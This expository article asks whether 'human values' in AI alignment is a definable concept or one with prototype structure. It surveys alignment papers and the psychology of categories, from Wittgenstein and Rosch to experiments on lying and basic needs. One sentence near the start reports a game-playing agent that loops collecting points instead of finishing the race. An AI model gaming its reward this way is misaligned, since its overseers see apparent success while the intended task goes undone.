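# Family-resemblance and prototype accounts of "human values"

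## What "human values" means in writing on AI alignment

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems act as people want them to, or as they ought to act. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, separates the technical problem of building values or principles into a system so that it reliably acts on them from the normative problem of choosing which values or principles to build in. In one of his examples of technical failure, an agent that researchers had trained to maximise its score in the computer game CoastRunners went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

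Writers on AI alignment usually state the goal as agreement with "human values", but few define the term. It could name a concept with a strict definition, a looser concept based on overlapping similarities and typical examples, or several different things that share a label. The difference matters to anyone who hopes to teach the concept to a machine.

Gabriel observes that "value" can be a place-holder for many things in AI alignment. He separates six possible targets for a designer: a person's instructions, their intentions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, the preferences they would have if rational and informed, their interests, and values proper. These targets can easily conflict. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit tells a shopping assistant to reorder last week's basket, which included cigarettes. Following his instruction or the preference his purchases reveal would mean buying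 the cigarettes, while following his informed preference or protecting his health would mean leaving them out. Gabriel roughly defines values proper as facts about what is good or bad and what ought to be promoted. He adds that designers could in practice only align a system with somebody's beliefs about value.

The companies that build language models have mostly either stipulated what "human values" means or left the question to the people they hire. Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, a paper from the AI company Anthropic, describe an assistant "aligned with human values, meaning that it is helpful, honest, and harmless". They chose these three words for being simple and memorable, but concede that the words are also subtle and ambiguous. In an appendix, they explain alignment more abstractly, as the degree of overlap between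 the ways two agents rank outcomes. They list questions this leaves open, including whether the rankings should express preferences, well-being or ethics, whose rankings count, and how to combine them when people differ.

A few months later, Anthropic's researchers trained an assistant by reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, people compare pairs of responses, and developers train a second model (the reward model) to predict their choices, then adjust the language model so that its responses score higher. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had crowdworkers make the comparisons and largely let them use their own intuitions about what "helpful" and "harmful" mean. Roughly 20 of these workers produced about 80% of the data. Their choices matched those of Anthropic's researchers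 about 63% of the time on average, while chance would give 50%.

In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, an OpenAI paper, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) say plainly that although the literature refers to human preferences or human values, they had aligned their model with the preferences of a particular set of labelers. These were about 40 contractors, mostly English speakers living in the United States or Southeast Asia, who were paid to follow instructions the researchers had written. The labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time.

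In more mathematical papers, a symbol stands in for the phrase. *Progressively Label Enhancement for Large Language Model Alignment* (2024), a typical example, aims for a language model that answers a query x with a response y consistent with "human values and preferences". A reward model R assigns each pair (x, y) a real number, higher where the response fits those values and preferences better, and the ideal language model maximises the expected value of R(x, y). Any meaning "human values" has here is contained in R, which in practice comes from data about which responses people prefer.

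### A survey of 94 papers

Smart, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, tried to measure how common this is. They began with four heavily cited "seed" papers: the three by Askell, Bai and Ouyang and their colleagues, and an earlier one by Christiano and colleagues on learning from human preferences. They then collected 576 papers from 2016 to 2024 that cite these, ranked them by citations, discarded those that mention value alignment only in passing, and kept 94. Two co-authors read each paper and filled in a rubric of thirteen questions, most with two possible answers plus "not applicable". The first draft of the rubric didn't ask whether a paper defines or describes value, because the team assumed that papers on value alignment would. They added the question after a first reading showed how few did.

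The table gives their main results, with two measures of how well the annotators agreed.

| Finding | Share of papers | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Values neither defined nor described | 79% | 75% | 0.22 |
| Preferences stand in for values | 82% | 86% | 0.47 |
| Values treated as measurable | 90% | 89% | 0.54 |
| No particular group of humans named | 91% | 80% | 0.30 |
| Method maximises a utility function | 87% | 84% | 0.37 |
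| Values treated as static | 53% | 51% | 0.13 |

Most of these authors measure preferences without describing them. Smart and colleagues use a distinction from the anthropologist David Graeber to explain what this leaves out. In the sociological sense, values are conceptions of what is ultimately good, proper or desirable in human life. In the economic sense, value is how much people desire a thing, as shown by what they will give up to get it. A choice between two chatbot responses looks more like evidence of the economic kind. IEAI (2026), an institute for AI ethics at the Technical University of Munich, finds that most deployed products also rest on the assumption that a system in line with people's preferences will be in line with their values. Gabriel had already given reasons to doubt this assumption, namely that people prefer things that harm them, some of their preferences concern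 how other people should live, and deprived people often learn to want little.

All four seed papers concern training or evaluating models with human preferences, and researchers who cite them are likely to work in the same tradition. The percentages for preferences and for utility functions therefore describe that tradition better than they describe the alignment literature as a whole. Smart and colleagues do not claim that the sample is complete.

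Low agreement between annotators is a more serious worry. Smart and colleagues put agreement at around 85% overall, but the fifteen rows of their table average about 70%. Raw agreement is also inflated when one answer dominates. Two annotators who answered at random, each saying "no definition" 79% of the time, would agree on about 67% of the papers (0.79² + 0.21²). Cohen's kappa corrects for this with the formula (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e), where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. A kappa of 0 means agreement is no better than chance, and 1 means it is perfect. On whether a paper defines value, kappa was only 0.22.

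The annotators' disagreement doesn't quite invalidate the 79% figure. If the figure pools both annotators' answers, as the paper's charts suggest, and the two disagreed on a quarter of the papers, then both found no definition in about two thirds of the sample and at least one found none in about nine tenths. At either end of that range, most of these papers leave values undefined. The finding about static values is much less reliable, since the annotators agreed on it barely half the time.

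McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment*, a review that drew its papers from a different source. They searched a general academic database for computer-science papers up to November 2023 and analysed 172 of them. Definitions of value alignment were diverse, often shallow and sometimes missing, even though the screening favoured papers that attempted one. Only one person coded the papers, so agreement between coders can't be checked. The review proposes defining value alignment as an ongoing process between humans and autonomous agents that expresses and implements "abstract values" in diverse contexts. This definition specifies alignment more precisely than values, which the review describes loosely as drivers of decision-making that people share across cultures.

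Neither review covers work after 2024, and usage since then is mixed. In *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026), people read a response and rate how much it emphasizes each of several values, on a six-point scale from none to very strong. This is again measurement, but of named values rather than bare preference. In *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its model to have, the company uses "good values" to mean genuine care and ethical motivation, combined with the practical wisdom to apply them. Anthropic says there that it does not have a fixed set of correct values in mind.

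### What a definition would be

A classical definition lists conditions that are each necessary and together sufficient for something to fall under a concept. A triangle, for example, is a closed plane figure with exactly three straight sides. A figure that fails any of these conditions, such as one with a curved side, is not a triangle, and any figure that meets them all is a triangle, however long and thin. The conditions determine the concept's extension, the set of things it applies to, and membership in that set is not a matter of degree.

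Few if any definitions in the alignment literature are classical. Smart and colleagues gave credit to papers that merely describe values, so the share with a classical definition must be smaller than the remaining fifth. "Helpful, honest, and harmless" looks like a classical definition, with three conditions on an aligned assistant. But Askell and colleagues expect the best behaviour to involve a compromise between the three, and necessary conditions do not allow compromise, because doing well on one cannot make up for failing another. They suggest a way to avoid this problem when only one person is involved. If harming someone is never in their interest, and withholding a benefit always harms them, then helpfulness and harmlessness reduce to one condition, and honesty reduces to it as well. The reduction does not help when people's interests conflict, as when one of them wants help building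 a bomb.

On a family-resemblance account, the members of a category are linked by overlapping similarities and need not all share any one feature. On a prototype account, people judge whether something belongs to a category by how well it fits a summary of the members' typical features, in which some features count more than others.

Such accounts have supporters in ethics. *Wittgenstein's Family Resemblance Clustering Algorithm* (2026), a machine-learning paper that reviews uses of the idea, gives courage, honesty, generosity and kindness as examples of things that resemble one another without sharing an essence. Smart and colleagues suggest a similar view of human values as "a category populated with highly variable instances", by analogy with a psychological theory of emotions. Their count of 94 papers does not test this suggestion.

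### Three claims that are easy to confuse

"Human values have prototype structure" can mean at least three things.

A family-resemblance or prototype account can be a claim about the category "human value". Honesty and friendship plainly belong to the category, but wealth, obedience and cleanliness are less clear cases. On this account, people sort such candidates by their likeness to typical values, and no set of conditions determines which ones count. The remark about courage, honesty, generosity and kindness is a claim of this kind, since it concerns what makes them all virtues and leaves open what makes an act courageous.

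A family-resemblance or prototype account can also be about a single value concept, such as fairness. It then claims that people judge acts as fair or unfair by their likeness to typical cases. Splitting a restaurant bill equally among friends who ate the same meal is a clear case of fairness, while splitting it by income is a less obvious one. Agreeing on a list of values would not settle whether people judge this way. *Foundational Moral Values for AI Alignment* (2023) contains the complaint that researchers have named helpfulness, harmlessness and honesty as their values, though it remains hard to say what each means under various conditions. Likewise, if a lawyer defined privacy by exact conditions, we still would not know whether wealth is a value.

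A family-resemblance or prototype account can also be about verdicts, such as "this act accords with human values". Such a verdict covers a whole act in its circumstances and usually involves several values. In one test case from *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles*, Lila is exhausted from looking after her family's grandmother. The eldest cousin cares about the wellbeing of the people involved and about the trust that keeps the family cooperative, and the response recommends stepping in with a shared rota. A reader could be sure that wellbeing and trust are human values, and know which parts of the advice serve each, but still be unsure whether the advice as a whole accords with human values. On this account, people settle such questions by comparing the act with typical cases of acting well or badly. That could be false even if each value had a prototype,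 because people might instead weigh the values against each other by a rule.

Disagreements may also come from something other than values. *Concept Alignment* (2024) argues that an AI system must first share the concepts people use to understand the world. In one of its examples, an adult and a child find it hard to agree on a fair allocation of juice because they understand the situation differently. Their disagreement would be poor evidence about the structure of fairness.

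Each of these claims therefore needs its own evidence. If people rate honesty a better example of a value than wealth, that supports the category claim but doesn't show how they recognise an honest act. If they rate some acts as better examples of fairness than others, that is evidence about the concept of fairness, and perhaps about similar concepts. The comparisons used to train language models are closest to verdicts, because a labeler chooses between whole responses. But the modest agreement rates of 63% and 73% do not show that the verdicts have prototype structure, because labelers applying strict rules could disagree just as much if their rules differed or some of them were careless.

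## How concepts without definitions sort cases

### Wittgenstein on games

The best-known argument that a category does not need a common feature is in Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations* (1953). Wittgenstein imagines a critic who complains that he has described many uses of language without stating the essence of language. He admits this and replies that the activities people call language have no one thing in common, and that people use the same word for them because they are related to one another in many different ways.

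Wittgenstein's example is the word "game". Chess has a winner and a loser, but patience has only one player, and a child who throws a ball at a wall and catches it isn't competing. Chess and tennis both take skill, though of different kinds. Ring-a-ring-a-roses is amusing but has little else in common with either. Wittgenstein compares these overlapping similarities to the resemblances in a family, where some members share a build and others an eye colour or a way of walking. He also compares the concept to a thread, which gets its strength from many overlapping fibres rather than from one fibre that runs its whole length.

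Having at least one feature from a long list, such as competition, skill or amusement, would make a poor definition of a game. A list long enough to include every game would also include lawsuits, which have winners, and jokes, which amuse. Wittgenstein considers the objection that having at least one of the listed features is itself something all games have in common, and dismisses it as playing with words.

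According to Wittgenstein, the word "game" has no exact boundary because nobody has drawn one. People can draw one for a special purpose, just as someone might define a pace as 75 centimetres, but they could already use the word without it. Suppose a parent asks a visitor to show the children a game, and he teaches them to gamble with dice. The parent can object that she didn't mean that sort of game, even if she hadn't thought of dice when she asked.

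Wittgenstein thinks ethics is a harder case than games. He compares looking for definitions in ethics to trying to draw sharp outlines for a picture whose colours all run together, where any outline would be as good as another. He suggests asking instead what sorts of examples we learned a word such as "good" from.

Philosophers still disagree about what these remarks establish, according to *Philosophical Investigations 65ff*, a commentary on them. Renford Bambrough, in an influential article of 1960–61, read them as an answer to the problem of universals. Overlapping resemblances offer a way to reject both the nominalist claim that games have only their name in common and the realist claim that they must share something more. But these resemblances do not explain why chess seems a clearer case of a game than ring-a-ring-a-roses, or how people decide whether an unfamiliar activity is a game.

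### The family-resemblance score

Rosch and Mervis (1975), in *Family Resemblances*, made the idea measurable. They chose 20 members, from typical to marginal, of each of six everyday categories, such as fruit, furniture and weapons. The weapons ranged from guns to screwdrivers. Twenty students had a minute and a half per item to list its attributes. Two judges then removed attributes that were plainly false and filled in obvious omissions.

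Rosch and Mervis weighted each attribute by the number of the category's members that had it. A member's score is the sum of the weights of its attributes:

score(x) = Σ n_f, summed over every feature f that x has,

where n_f is the number of members with feature f.

Here is an invented example with four candidate human values and five features. The bottom row gives the weight of each feature.

| | Endorsed on reflection | Guides choices | Admired | Valued for itself | Widely shared | Score |
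|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | yes | yes | yes | | yes | 9 |
| Friendship | yes | yes | | yes | yes | 10 |
| Pleasure | | | | yes | yes | 5 |
| Wealth | | yes | | | | 3 |
| Weight | 2 | 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 | |

No feature belongs to all four values (friendship, honesty, pleasure and wealth), and pleasure and wealth share none. Friendship is still the most representative, just ahead of honesty, because the other values tend to share its features.

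In the real data, the scores closely followed how typical other people had judged each item to be. The rank correlations were between 0.84 and 0.94, where 1 means identical orderings, and they barely changed when Rosch and Mervis used the logarithm of each weight instead. Four of the categories had just one attribute that was true of all 20 members, and two had none. Some of these shared attributes did not distinguish members from non-members. For example, "you eat it" is true of every fruit, but also of bread.

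People who heard about the results often insisted that the members of a category must share many features, even when they couldn't name one without a counterexample. Rosch and Mervis think this is because people have the most typical members in mind, and those do share many features. The five most typical vehicles had 36 attributes in common, while the five least typical had 2. For fruit the numbers were 16 and 0. Someone who hears "fruit" and thinks of apples and oranges will find plenty of common features. The same could happen to someone who hears "human values" and thinks of honesty and friendship, which share three features in the invented example.

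These correlations do not show that overlap makes a member typical, so Rosch and Mervis also taught people artificial categories of letter strings. In one set, strings differed only in how many letters they shared with a rival category. People made about 7 errors learning the strings that shared the fewest letters and nearly 13 learning those that shared the most, and they rated the strings that shared fewer as more typical.

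The score only ranks the members of a list that somebody has already drawn up. It gives wealth 3 points but cannot show whether wealth belongs on the list. Tomatoes appeared in Rosch and Mervis's lists of both fruits and vegetables. Rosch and Mervis call family resemblance a descriptive principle and leave open how people mentally sort a new case.

### Prototypes and exemplars

The prototype model is one account of that process. To compare a new case with the stored summary of typical features, it adds up the weights of those that the case has:

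S(x) = Σ w_k f_k(x), and x belongs to the category if S(x) ≥ t.

Here f_k(x) is 1 if x has feature k and 0 otherwise, w_k is the weight of that feature, and t is a threshold. With the weights in the table and a threshold of 4, honesty, friendship and pleasure qualify as human values and wealth does not. A new candidate, cleanliness, scores 6 if it guides choices and is widely shared, so it also qualifies. Raising the threshold to 6 would exclude pleasure but keep cleanliness.

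A prototype in this sense is different from the most typical member of a category. A robin is a typical bird, but Hampton (2015), in *Categories, Prototypes and Exemplars*, points out that its red breast is not part of the general idea of a bird. In the table, no value has all five features of the prototype.

The threshold also explains how two things can differ in typicality while both clearly belong. Robins are more typical birds than penguins, for example, though both are fully birds. Hampton (2007), in *Typicality, Graded Membership, and Vagueness*, treats typicality and degree of membership as two functions of the same similarity. Typicality keeps rising as an item gets closer to the prototype. Membership stays at 0 for dissimilar items, rises through a region of borderline cases, then levels off at 1. He tested this on earlier judgments of 482 items in 17 categories, and the share of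 people who put an item in a category roughly followed this S-shaped curve, with systematic deviations. In *Similarity-based categorization and fuzziness of natural categories*, he traced some of these deviations to unfamiliar items and stray associations.

All of this evidence pools the answers of many people, so a group in which everyone applied a different strict definition might produce the same curve. Hampton reports that Michael McCloskey and Sam Glucksberg checked for this in 1978 by asking the same people to sort the same items again some weeks later. People with strict private definitions should have repeated their answers, but the participants often changed theirs, mostly on the items they had disagreed about with one another. Some differences between individuals were stable, but much of the uncertainty was within each person.

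On an exemplar model, people store no summary. They remember particular cases and sort a new case by its similarity to all of them. Nosofsky (1988), in *Exemplar-Based Accounts of Relations Between Classification, Recognition, and Typicality*, sets out the best-known version. Each case is a point in a space with one dimension per feature. Where people can easily attend to the features one at a time, the distance between cases i and j is the sum of their differences on each dimension m:

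d_ij = Σ |x_im − x_jm|

Similarity falls exponentially with distance:

s_ij = e^(−d_ij)

The probability that someone puts case i in category J is that category's share of the summed similarity:

P(J | i) = Σ_(j in J) N_j s_ij / Σ_K Σ_(k in K) N_k s_ik

N_j is how often the person has met case j, and the denominator adds up the same sum for every candidate category K. Because of the exponential, close matches count far more than distant ones. Two cases at distance 1 have a similarity of 0.37, and two at distance 4 have a similarity of 0.02.

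The two models make different predictions when a category has more than one centre. In one of Hampton's examples, small metal spoons and large wooden spoons are both more typical than small wooden or large metal ones. Pheasants are another example, because males and females look so different that a bird halfway between them would not be a typical pheasant.

A prototype that adds up weighted features could fail to separate fair cases from unfair ones. Suppose two people do a job and divide the pay. The division is fair if they did equal work and get equal pay, or if one did more work and gets more pay. Equal pay for unequal work is unfair, and so is unequal pay for equal work. If the prototype gives weight a to equal work and weight b to equal pay, the two fair cases score a + b and 0, while the two unfair cases score a and b. Both pairs have the same total, so no threshold can have both fair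 cases above it and both unfair cases below.

An exemplar model can tell fair cases from unfair ones. Suppose someone remembers four cases, one for each combination of equal or unequal work and equal or unequal pay. The two cases where work and pay are both equal or both unequal are fair, and the other two are unfair. Cases are a distance of 2 apart if they differ in work or pay, and 4 apart if they differ in both. She then meets a new case of equal work and equal pay. Its similarity is 1 to the fair case it matches, e^(−4), or 0.02, to the other fair case, and e^(−2), or 0.14, to each unfair case. The model therefore gives a probability of 1.02 / (1.02 + 0.27) = 0.79 that she calls the new case fair.

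A defender of prototypes could add a third feature, "pay matches work", which sorts all four cases by itself. But to choose that feature, the defender must already have a good idea of what makes a division fair.

Exemplar models can also reproduce effects that look like evidence for prototypes. Nosofsky reanalysed an experiment in which people learned to sort descriptions of club members by age, education and marital status. Afterwards they were most confident about the perfectly typical member of each club, whom they had not seen during training. Nosofsky's model stores only the cases people did see, but its predictions had a rank correlation of 0.95 with their confidence. The typical member gets a high score because that description resembles many remembered members of the same club and differs from those of the other. However, Nosofsky chose the model's one adjustable number to fit the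 data, and he compared only the order of the ratings.

For everyday nouns, exemplar models do modestly better than prototype models. Hampton reviews work by Gert Storms's group in Leuven, which found that an item's similarity to the 7 to 10 members people most often mention generally predicted typicality and sorting times better than its similarity to a prototype. But when 20 people sorted 30 exotic foods into fruits and vegetables, the two models did about equally well, and combining them worked better than using either alone. Hampton regards the models as two ends of a continuum, from full abstraction to complete memory of cases.

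Almost all this evidence comes from concrete categories. In a 1981 study, Hampton asked people to perform the same tasks with abstract concepts, and they found each task difficult. Findings about categories such as furniture may therefore not apply to concepts such as fairness, and this needs to be tested.

### Four objections

In 1983 the psychologists Sharon Armstrong, Lila Gleitman and Henry Gleitman reported that people rate some even numbers as better examples of an even number than others. "Even" has a classical definition, divisibility by two, which every even number meets completely. Typicality ratings therefore cannot show that a concept lacks a definition.

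Rosch and Mervis had in effect conceded this already, since they held that family resemblance applies to categories with or without defining features. They found that chairs and cars have many features in common, and that typicality still correlated with the features that varied. Hampton asks for more evidence than typicality before concluding that a concept has prototype structure. People should also disagree about borderline cases and about which attributes matter, and no set of attributes should fit all the members and nothing else. The concept of an even number fails these tests. However, a concept can fail some of them and still have a prototype. The concept of a bird fails the last one, because "feathered bipedal creature" fits all birds and nothing else alive, but Hampton sees no reason to think that people represent birds differently from fish. The objection shows that typicality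 ratings alone don't establish prototype structure, but it doesn't undermine the prototype model where there is other evidence for it.

Daniel Osherson and Edward Smith objected in 1981 that prototypes do not combine the way meanings do. People understand phrases they have never heard before, such as "round shiny red apple", apparently by combining the meanings of the words. If concepts are prototypes, there should also be a rule for combining prototypes. An obvious candidate comes from fuzzy logic, which allows degrees of membership. Under this rule, a thing's degree of membership in "red apple" is the lower of its degrees in "red" and "apple", so it can never be higher than its degree in "apple". But a perfect red apple seems to be a better example of a red apple than of an apple.

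Hampton replies that this confuses typicality with membership. The perfect red apple has a membership of 1 in both "apple" and "red apple", and only its typicality is higher in the second. He also doubts that people combine concepts logically. In an experiment by Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, people read about Linda, who had been involved in liberal politics at college, and judged that she was more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. That is impossible, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. In another study, by Martin Jönsson and Hampton, people found "all sofas have backrests" more likely to be true than "all uncomfortable handmade sofas have backrests", although the first statement entails the second. Their idea of an uncomfortable sofa apparently interfered with their idea of a backrest.

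These results are good evidence that similarity influences how people think about combinations, but weaker evidence about what the combinations mean, because people can recognise both answers as mistakes. Jerry Fodor and Ernest Lepore reject the idea that concepts are prototypes because they think concepts must combine in a regular way and prototypes do not. Defenders of prototypes must at least admit that prototypes are only part of what someone knows. Anyone who understands "fair punishment" knows that it is a kind of punishment, however little it resembles typical punishments.

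The third objection is that any two things are alike in endless ways. Honesty and wealth, for example, are both older than the printing press. Gregory Murphy and Douglas Medin argued in 1985 that similarity cannot explain a category until something explains which similarities count. In their view, people's theories about the world explain this.

The table of values shows how much the ranking depends on the choice of features. Suppose it had two more features, "can come by luck" and "others may envy it", and friendship, pleasure and wealth had both. Each new feature would have a weight of 3. Wealth would rise from 3 to 9 and pleasure would rise to 11, while honesty would stay at 9. Wealth would then tie with honesty, and pleasure would rank above it.

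Rosch and Mervis can partly defend their choice of features because their students made it, but this shows which features people find relevant without explaining why. Murphy and Medin propose that people put a thing in the category that best explains what they observe about it. As Hampton describes this view, the concept of a bird includes the knowledge that wings and light bones enable it to fly, and that flying enables it to escape predators. The view also helps to explain a case in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts*. If a surgeon alters a dog to look exactly like a raccoon, most people, including children, say that it is still a dog. They might likewise refuse to call a bribe generous, however much it looked like a gift.

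Many prototype theorists have responded by adding causal and explanatory links to their prototypes. This seems a reasonable repair, but it means giving up the claim that similarity alone sorts cases. It also creates a new source of disagreement when the subject is values. A hedonist, who believes that only pleasure is worth wanting for itself, would put nearly all the weight on a feature that honesty lacks in the table.

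Machery (2009), in the précis of his book *Doing without Concepts*, questions whether "concept" names one kind of thing. He finds that psychologists use the word for a body of knowledge that people keep in long-term memory and bring to mind by default when they classify, reason or talk about something. He accepts that such knowledge exists. Two people's typicality ratings correlate at only about 0.5, but one person's ratings of the same items on two occasions correlate at around 0.8, which suggests that each person draws on something fairly stable. But none of the main theories explains all the findings, and he concludes that psychologists should probably give up the notion of a concept.

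One of Machery's reasons is that a person may have several concepts of the same thing. Someone may know that water is usually transparent and also that it consists of H2O molecules. If these beliefs led her to opposite judgments about some liquid, and she thought neither should override the other, Machery would credit her with two concepts of water. By contrast, the belief that grandmothers are mothers of parents overrides the belief that they have grey hair, so both can be part of one concept of grandmother.

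Hampton accepts that concepts vary in kind but doesn't draw the same conclusion. He thinks some concepts are close to prototypes, others are collections of remembered cases, and scientific concepts often have explicit definitions. For the study of values, Machery's test is more useful than a verdict on the word "concept". A person might remember particular fair and unfair acts, have a general impression of what fair acts are like, and believe a rule about equal treatment. If she always followed the rule when these conflicted, the impression would be only a shortcut, as grey hair is for identifying grandmothers. If she held to both the impression and the rule, it would be a mistake to ask whether her concept of fairness is a prototype or a rule.

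### Property clusters held together by causes

If people's theories select the features that count, a cluster of features could still reflect only what those people happen to believe. The philosopher Richard Boyd gave one answer in the 1980s. He argued that some properties occur together because having some of them makes the others more likely, or because a common mechanism produces them. He called these homeostatic property clusters, by analogy with the processes that keep a body's temperature steady. Biological species are the standard example. Members of a species interbreed and have common ancestors, so the same traits keep occurring together, though an individual can lack almost any one of them. These causes keep the traits together however people choose to list them, even though the species has no classical definition.

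Boyd applied the idea to moral goodness. On his account, the things that satisfy important human needs, such as friendship, cooperation and control over one's own life, tend to support one another under favourable conditions. The members of this cluster are the goods themselves, whereas the table above listed features of goods. If people form friendships more easily when they can rely on each other's honesty, and friends have extra reasons to be honest, then honesty and friendship would belong together regardless of what a group of students wrote down about them. This is partly an empirical claim, because it implies that making people less honest should also damage their friendships. Wealth might belong in the cluster too if poverty turned out to strain friendships.

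Boyd's clusters are in the world, while prototypes and exemplars are in people's heads, so what a person has in her head can fail to match the cluster. This helps explain what it means to get a category wrong. Hampton remarks that a person whose prototype of a snake is slimy will correct it the first time she touches one. Boyd's account would allow a similar correction for values, since a person who left friendship out of her idea of a good life could be missing something that the other goods depend on.

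But causes can also bind bad things together. Fear, secrecy and corruption sustain one another in a police state, so they form a real cluster even though they are bad. Boyd relies on human needs to tell good clusters from bad ones, but people who disagree about values are likely to disagree about which needs are important.

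## Experiments on whether moral concepts are organised around typical examples

The philosopher Brian Weatherson argued that experiments on words like "weapon" matter to philosophy only if the results extend to words like "justice" (quoted in Pölzler and Hannikainen, 2022, *The typicality effect in basic needs*). A few linguists and psychologists have run experiments on moral words, beginning with "lie".

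### Lies

In 1981 the linguists Linda Coleman and Paul Kay proposed that in a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it is false, and the speaker means to deceive. They wrote eight short stories, one for each combination of these features being present or absent, and asked people to rate on a scale whether the character had lied. Under a classical definition built from the three features, every story should score either near the top of the scale, as a lie, or near the bottom, as a non-lie. In a summary quoted by the language blog hellog (2016), Coleman and Kay report that the story with all three features scored by far the highest and the story with none by far the lowest. They took the overall pattern of answers to confirm that "lie" has a prototype.

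*Indonesians do not believe in lying* (Adha, 2020) repeated the experiment with 120 Indonesian speakers, using translated and slightly altered stories. People said whether the character had lied and how sure they were that others would agree. A confident "lie" scored 7, a confident "not a lie" scored 1, and "can't say" scored 4.

| Story | False | Believed false | Meant to deceive | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
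| A man denies eating a cake that he ate | yes | yes | yes | 6.89 |
| A guest politely calls a dismal party terrific | yes | yes | | 5.25 |
| A boy hides a trip to play video games by saying he will pass the cookie store, which has moved | yes | | yes | 5.05 |
| A nurse mixes up two charts and names the wrong operation | yes | | | 4.59 |
| A girl avoids a test by saying she is sick, and turns out to be | | yes | yes | 3.27 |
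| A woman hides a meeting with her ex-boyfriend by saying, truthfully, that he has been ill | | | yes | 3.22 |
| A man with football tickets calls in sick, and turns out to be | | yes | | 1.63 |
| A chess player says truthfully who moved a pawn | | | | 1.24 |

The scores do not fall into two groups. In twelve pairs of stories, one story has the same features as the other plus one more, and in all twelve it has the higher mean. On average, a statement's falsity added about 3.1 points, an intention to deceive 1.4, and the speaker's belief that the statement was false 0.7. This roughly fits a prototype with weighted features. The weights can vary, since English speakers in the original study gave the most weight to the speaker's belief. Adha's suggestion that belief may play no part in the Indonesian concept seems too strong, because the man who lied about the cake scored nearly two points more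 than the boy who was wrong about the cookie store.

The two most extreme scores are weaker evidence than they look because Adha, following Coleman and Kay's method, excluded 18 people who gave the wrong answer to the cake or chess story. Those stories were therefore bound to score near 7 and 1. Each combination of features also appeared in only one story, and the danger of the nurse's mistake, which some people commented on, may have raised her story's score. That story's average of 4.59 could come from many people who were unsure or from a group that split between "lie" and "not a lie". If the group split, each person might still have been applying a strict definition.

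Some researchers defend a strict condition. According to Adha, Turri and Turri concluded in 2015 that a statement must actually be false to be a lie. On their view, the girl who turned out to be sick only thought she was lying. The Indonesian scores fit this condition fairly well, since all four false statements scored above 4 and all four true ones scored below it. But falsity alone can't explain why the cake story scored more than two points higher than the nurse's.

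These experiments are relevant to the claim that individual value concepts have prototypes, because lying is the most obvious way to be dishonest. They do not establish whether honesty is a typical human value, or whether a polite lie to a host is consistent with human values overall.

### Crimes and just decisions

Hampton (1981), in *An investigation of the nature of abstract concepts*, tested eight concepts, including "a crime" and "a just decision". First, 32 students in London listed what matters in deciding whether something falls under each concept. Nine other people then suggested examples and non-examples, and five judges helped to choose 16 of these items per concept: four typical examples, four atypical examples, four related non-examples and four unrelated non-examples. Four students per concept rated how far each item had each listed feature, from −2 to 2, and Hampton added up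 the ratings.

If a concept has prototype structure, ranking items by these totals should place typical examples first, followed by atypical examples, related non-examples and unrelated non-examples. Hampton measured departures from this order by counting the swaps of neighbouring items needed to produce it.

| Concept | Swaps needed |
|---|---|
| A science | 2 |
| A work of art | 3 |
| A crime | 3 |
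| A kind of work | 6 |
| A just decision | 7 |
| A belief | 12 |
| An instinct | 16 |
| A rule | 21 |

Hampton counted the first five concepts as reasonably good fits with the prototype account. For "crime", murder and robbery were typical examples, drink-driving and treason were atypical ones, and adultery was a related non-example. People listed 11 features that all eight tested crimes shared, but these did not amount to a definition of crime. Only "science" could have been defined by shared features.

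Legislators can give a particular offence exact conditions even if the everyday concept of a crime has none. Hampton recalls serving on a London jury and hearing the judge explain the offence of receiving stolen goods. The accused must have had the property, someone must have stolen it earlier, and the accused must have known that it was stolen.

The results for "just decision" are the most relevant to values, and they are mixed. The four typical examples, including freeing an innocent person and giving women the vote, scored highest. But tossing a coin to settle an argument, which was supposed to be a non-example, scored higher than two of the atypical examples, the declaration of war in 1939 and the death sentence, perhaps because a coin is impartial. Only two of the 16 features applied to all eight examples, that someone makes the decision and that it rests on moral principles. Even "is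 fair" did not apply to all of them.

Hampton found no alternative definition for the three concepts that did not fit, whether as a list of necessary features or as a choice between features. People also found it harder to pick examples and list features for the concepts that fitted badly, so the method may have failed. The oddest case was "rule", because atypical rules, such as the ban on incest, tended to have more of the listed features than typical ones, such as "no smoking in school". Hampton suggests that people may have called a rule typical because they came across it often.

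He also suggests a more general explanation. Concepts like these involve an agent, a motive and an effect, and may depend on how the three are related. Adding up separate features leaves those relations out, as it did with the division of pay. On this evidence, "just decision" has clear central cases, but a sum of features is a poor guide to the disputed ones. Only four people rated each concept's features, so a gap of a few points seems to warrant little confidence.

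### Basic needs

Pölzler and Hannikainen ran the most thorough of these experiments, four preregistered studies on the concept of a basic need. Philosophers have usually defined basic needs by conditions, such as being necessary to avoid serious harm. The studies tested whether ordinary people's concept is also defined by conditions.

In the first study, researchers asked people what basic needs are and what comes to mind when thinking of them, with instructions to list at least ten things. All 95 people whose answers they analysed gave examples, such as water or shelter, and none gave a condition, such as "necessary to prevent harm". This is less striking than it sounds, because asking for at least ten things invites examples. By contrast, when Hampton asked his students what matters in deciding whether something is a crime, they readily listed features.

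In the second study, 302 other people rated 30 items as examples of a basic need, from 1 (very good) to 7 (very poor). The table compares some of the ratings with the earlier lists.

| Item | People who listed it, out of 95 | Mean position in their lists | Mean rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Water | 84 | 2.20 | 1.27 |
| Food | 95 | 1.82 | 1.31 |
| Air | 17 | 3.29 | 1.35 |
| Shelter | 69 | 3.04 | 1.42 |
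| Freedom | 7 | 5.14 | 2.34 |
| Love | 20 | 4.50 | 2.36 |
| Respect | 3 | 8.00 | 3.00 |
| Entertainment | 4 | 5.00 | 4.17 |
| Religion | 3 | 4.33 | 5.04 |

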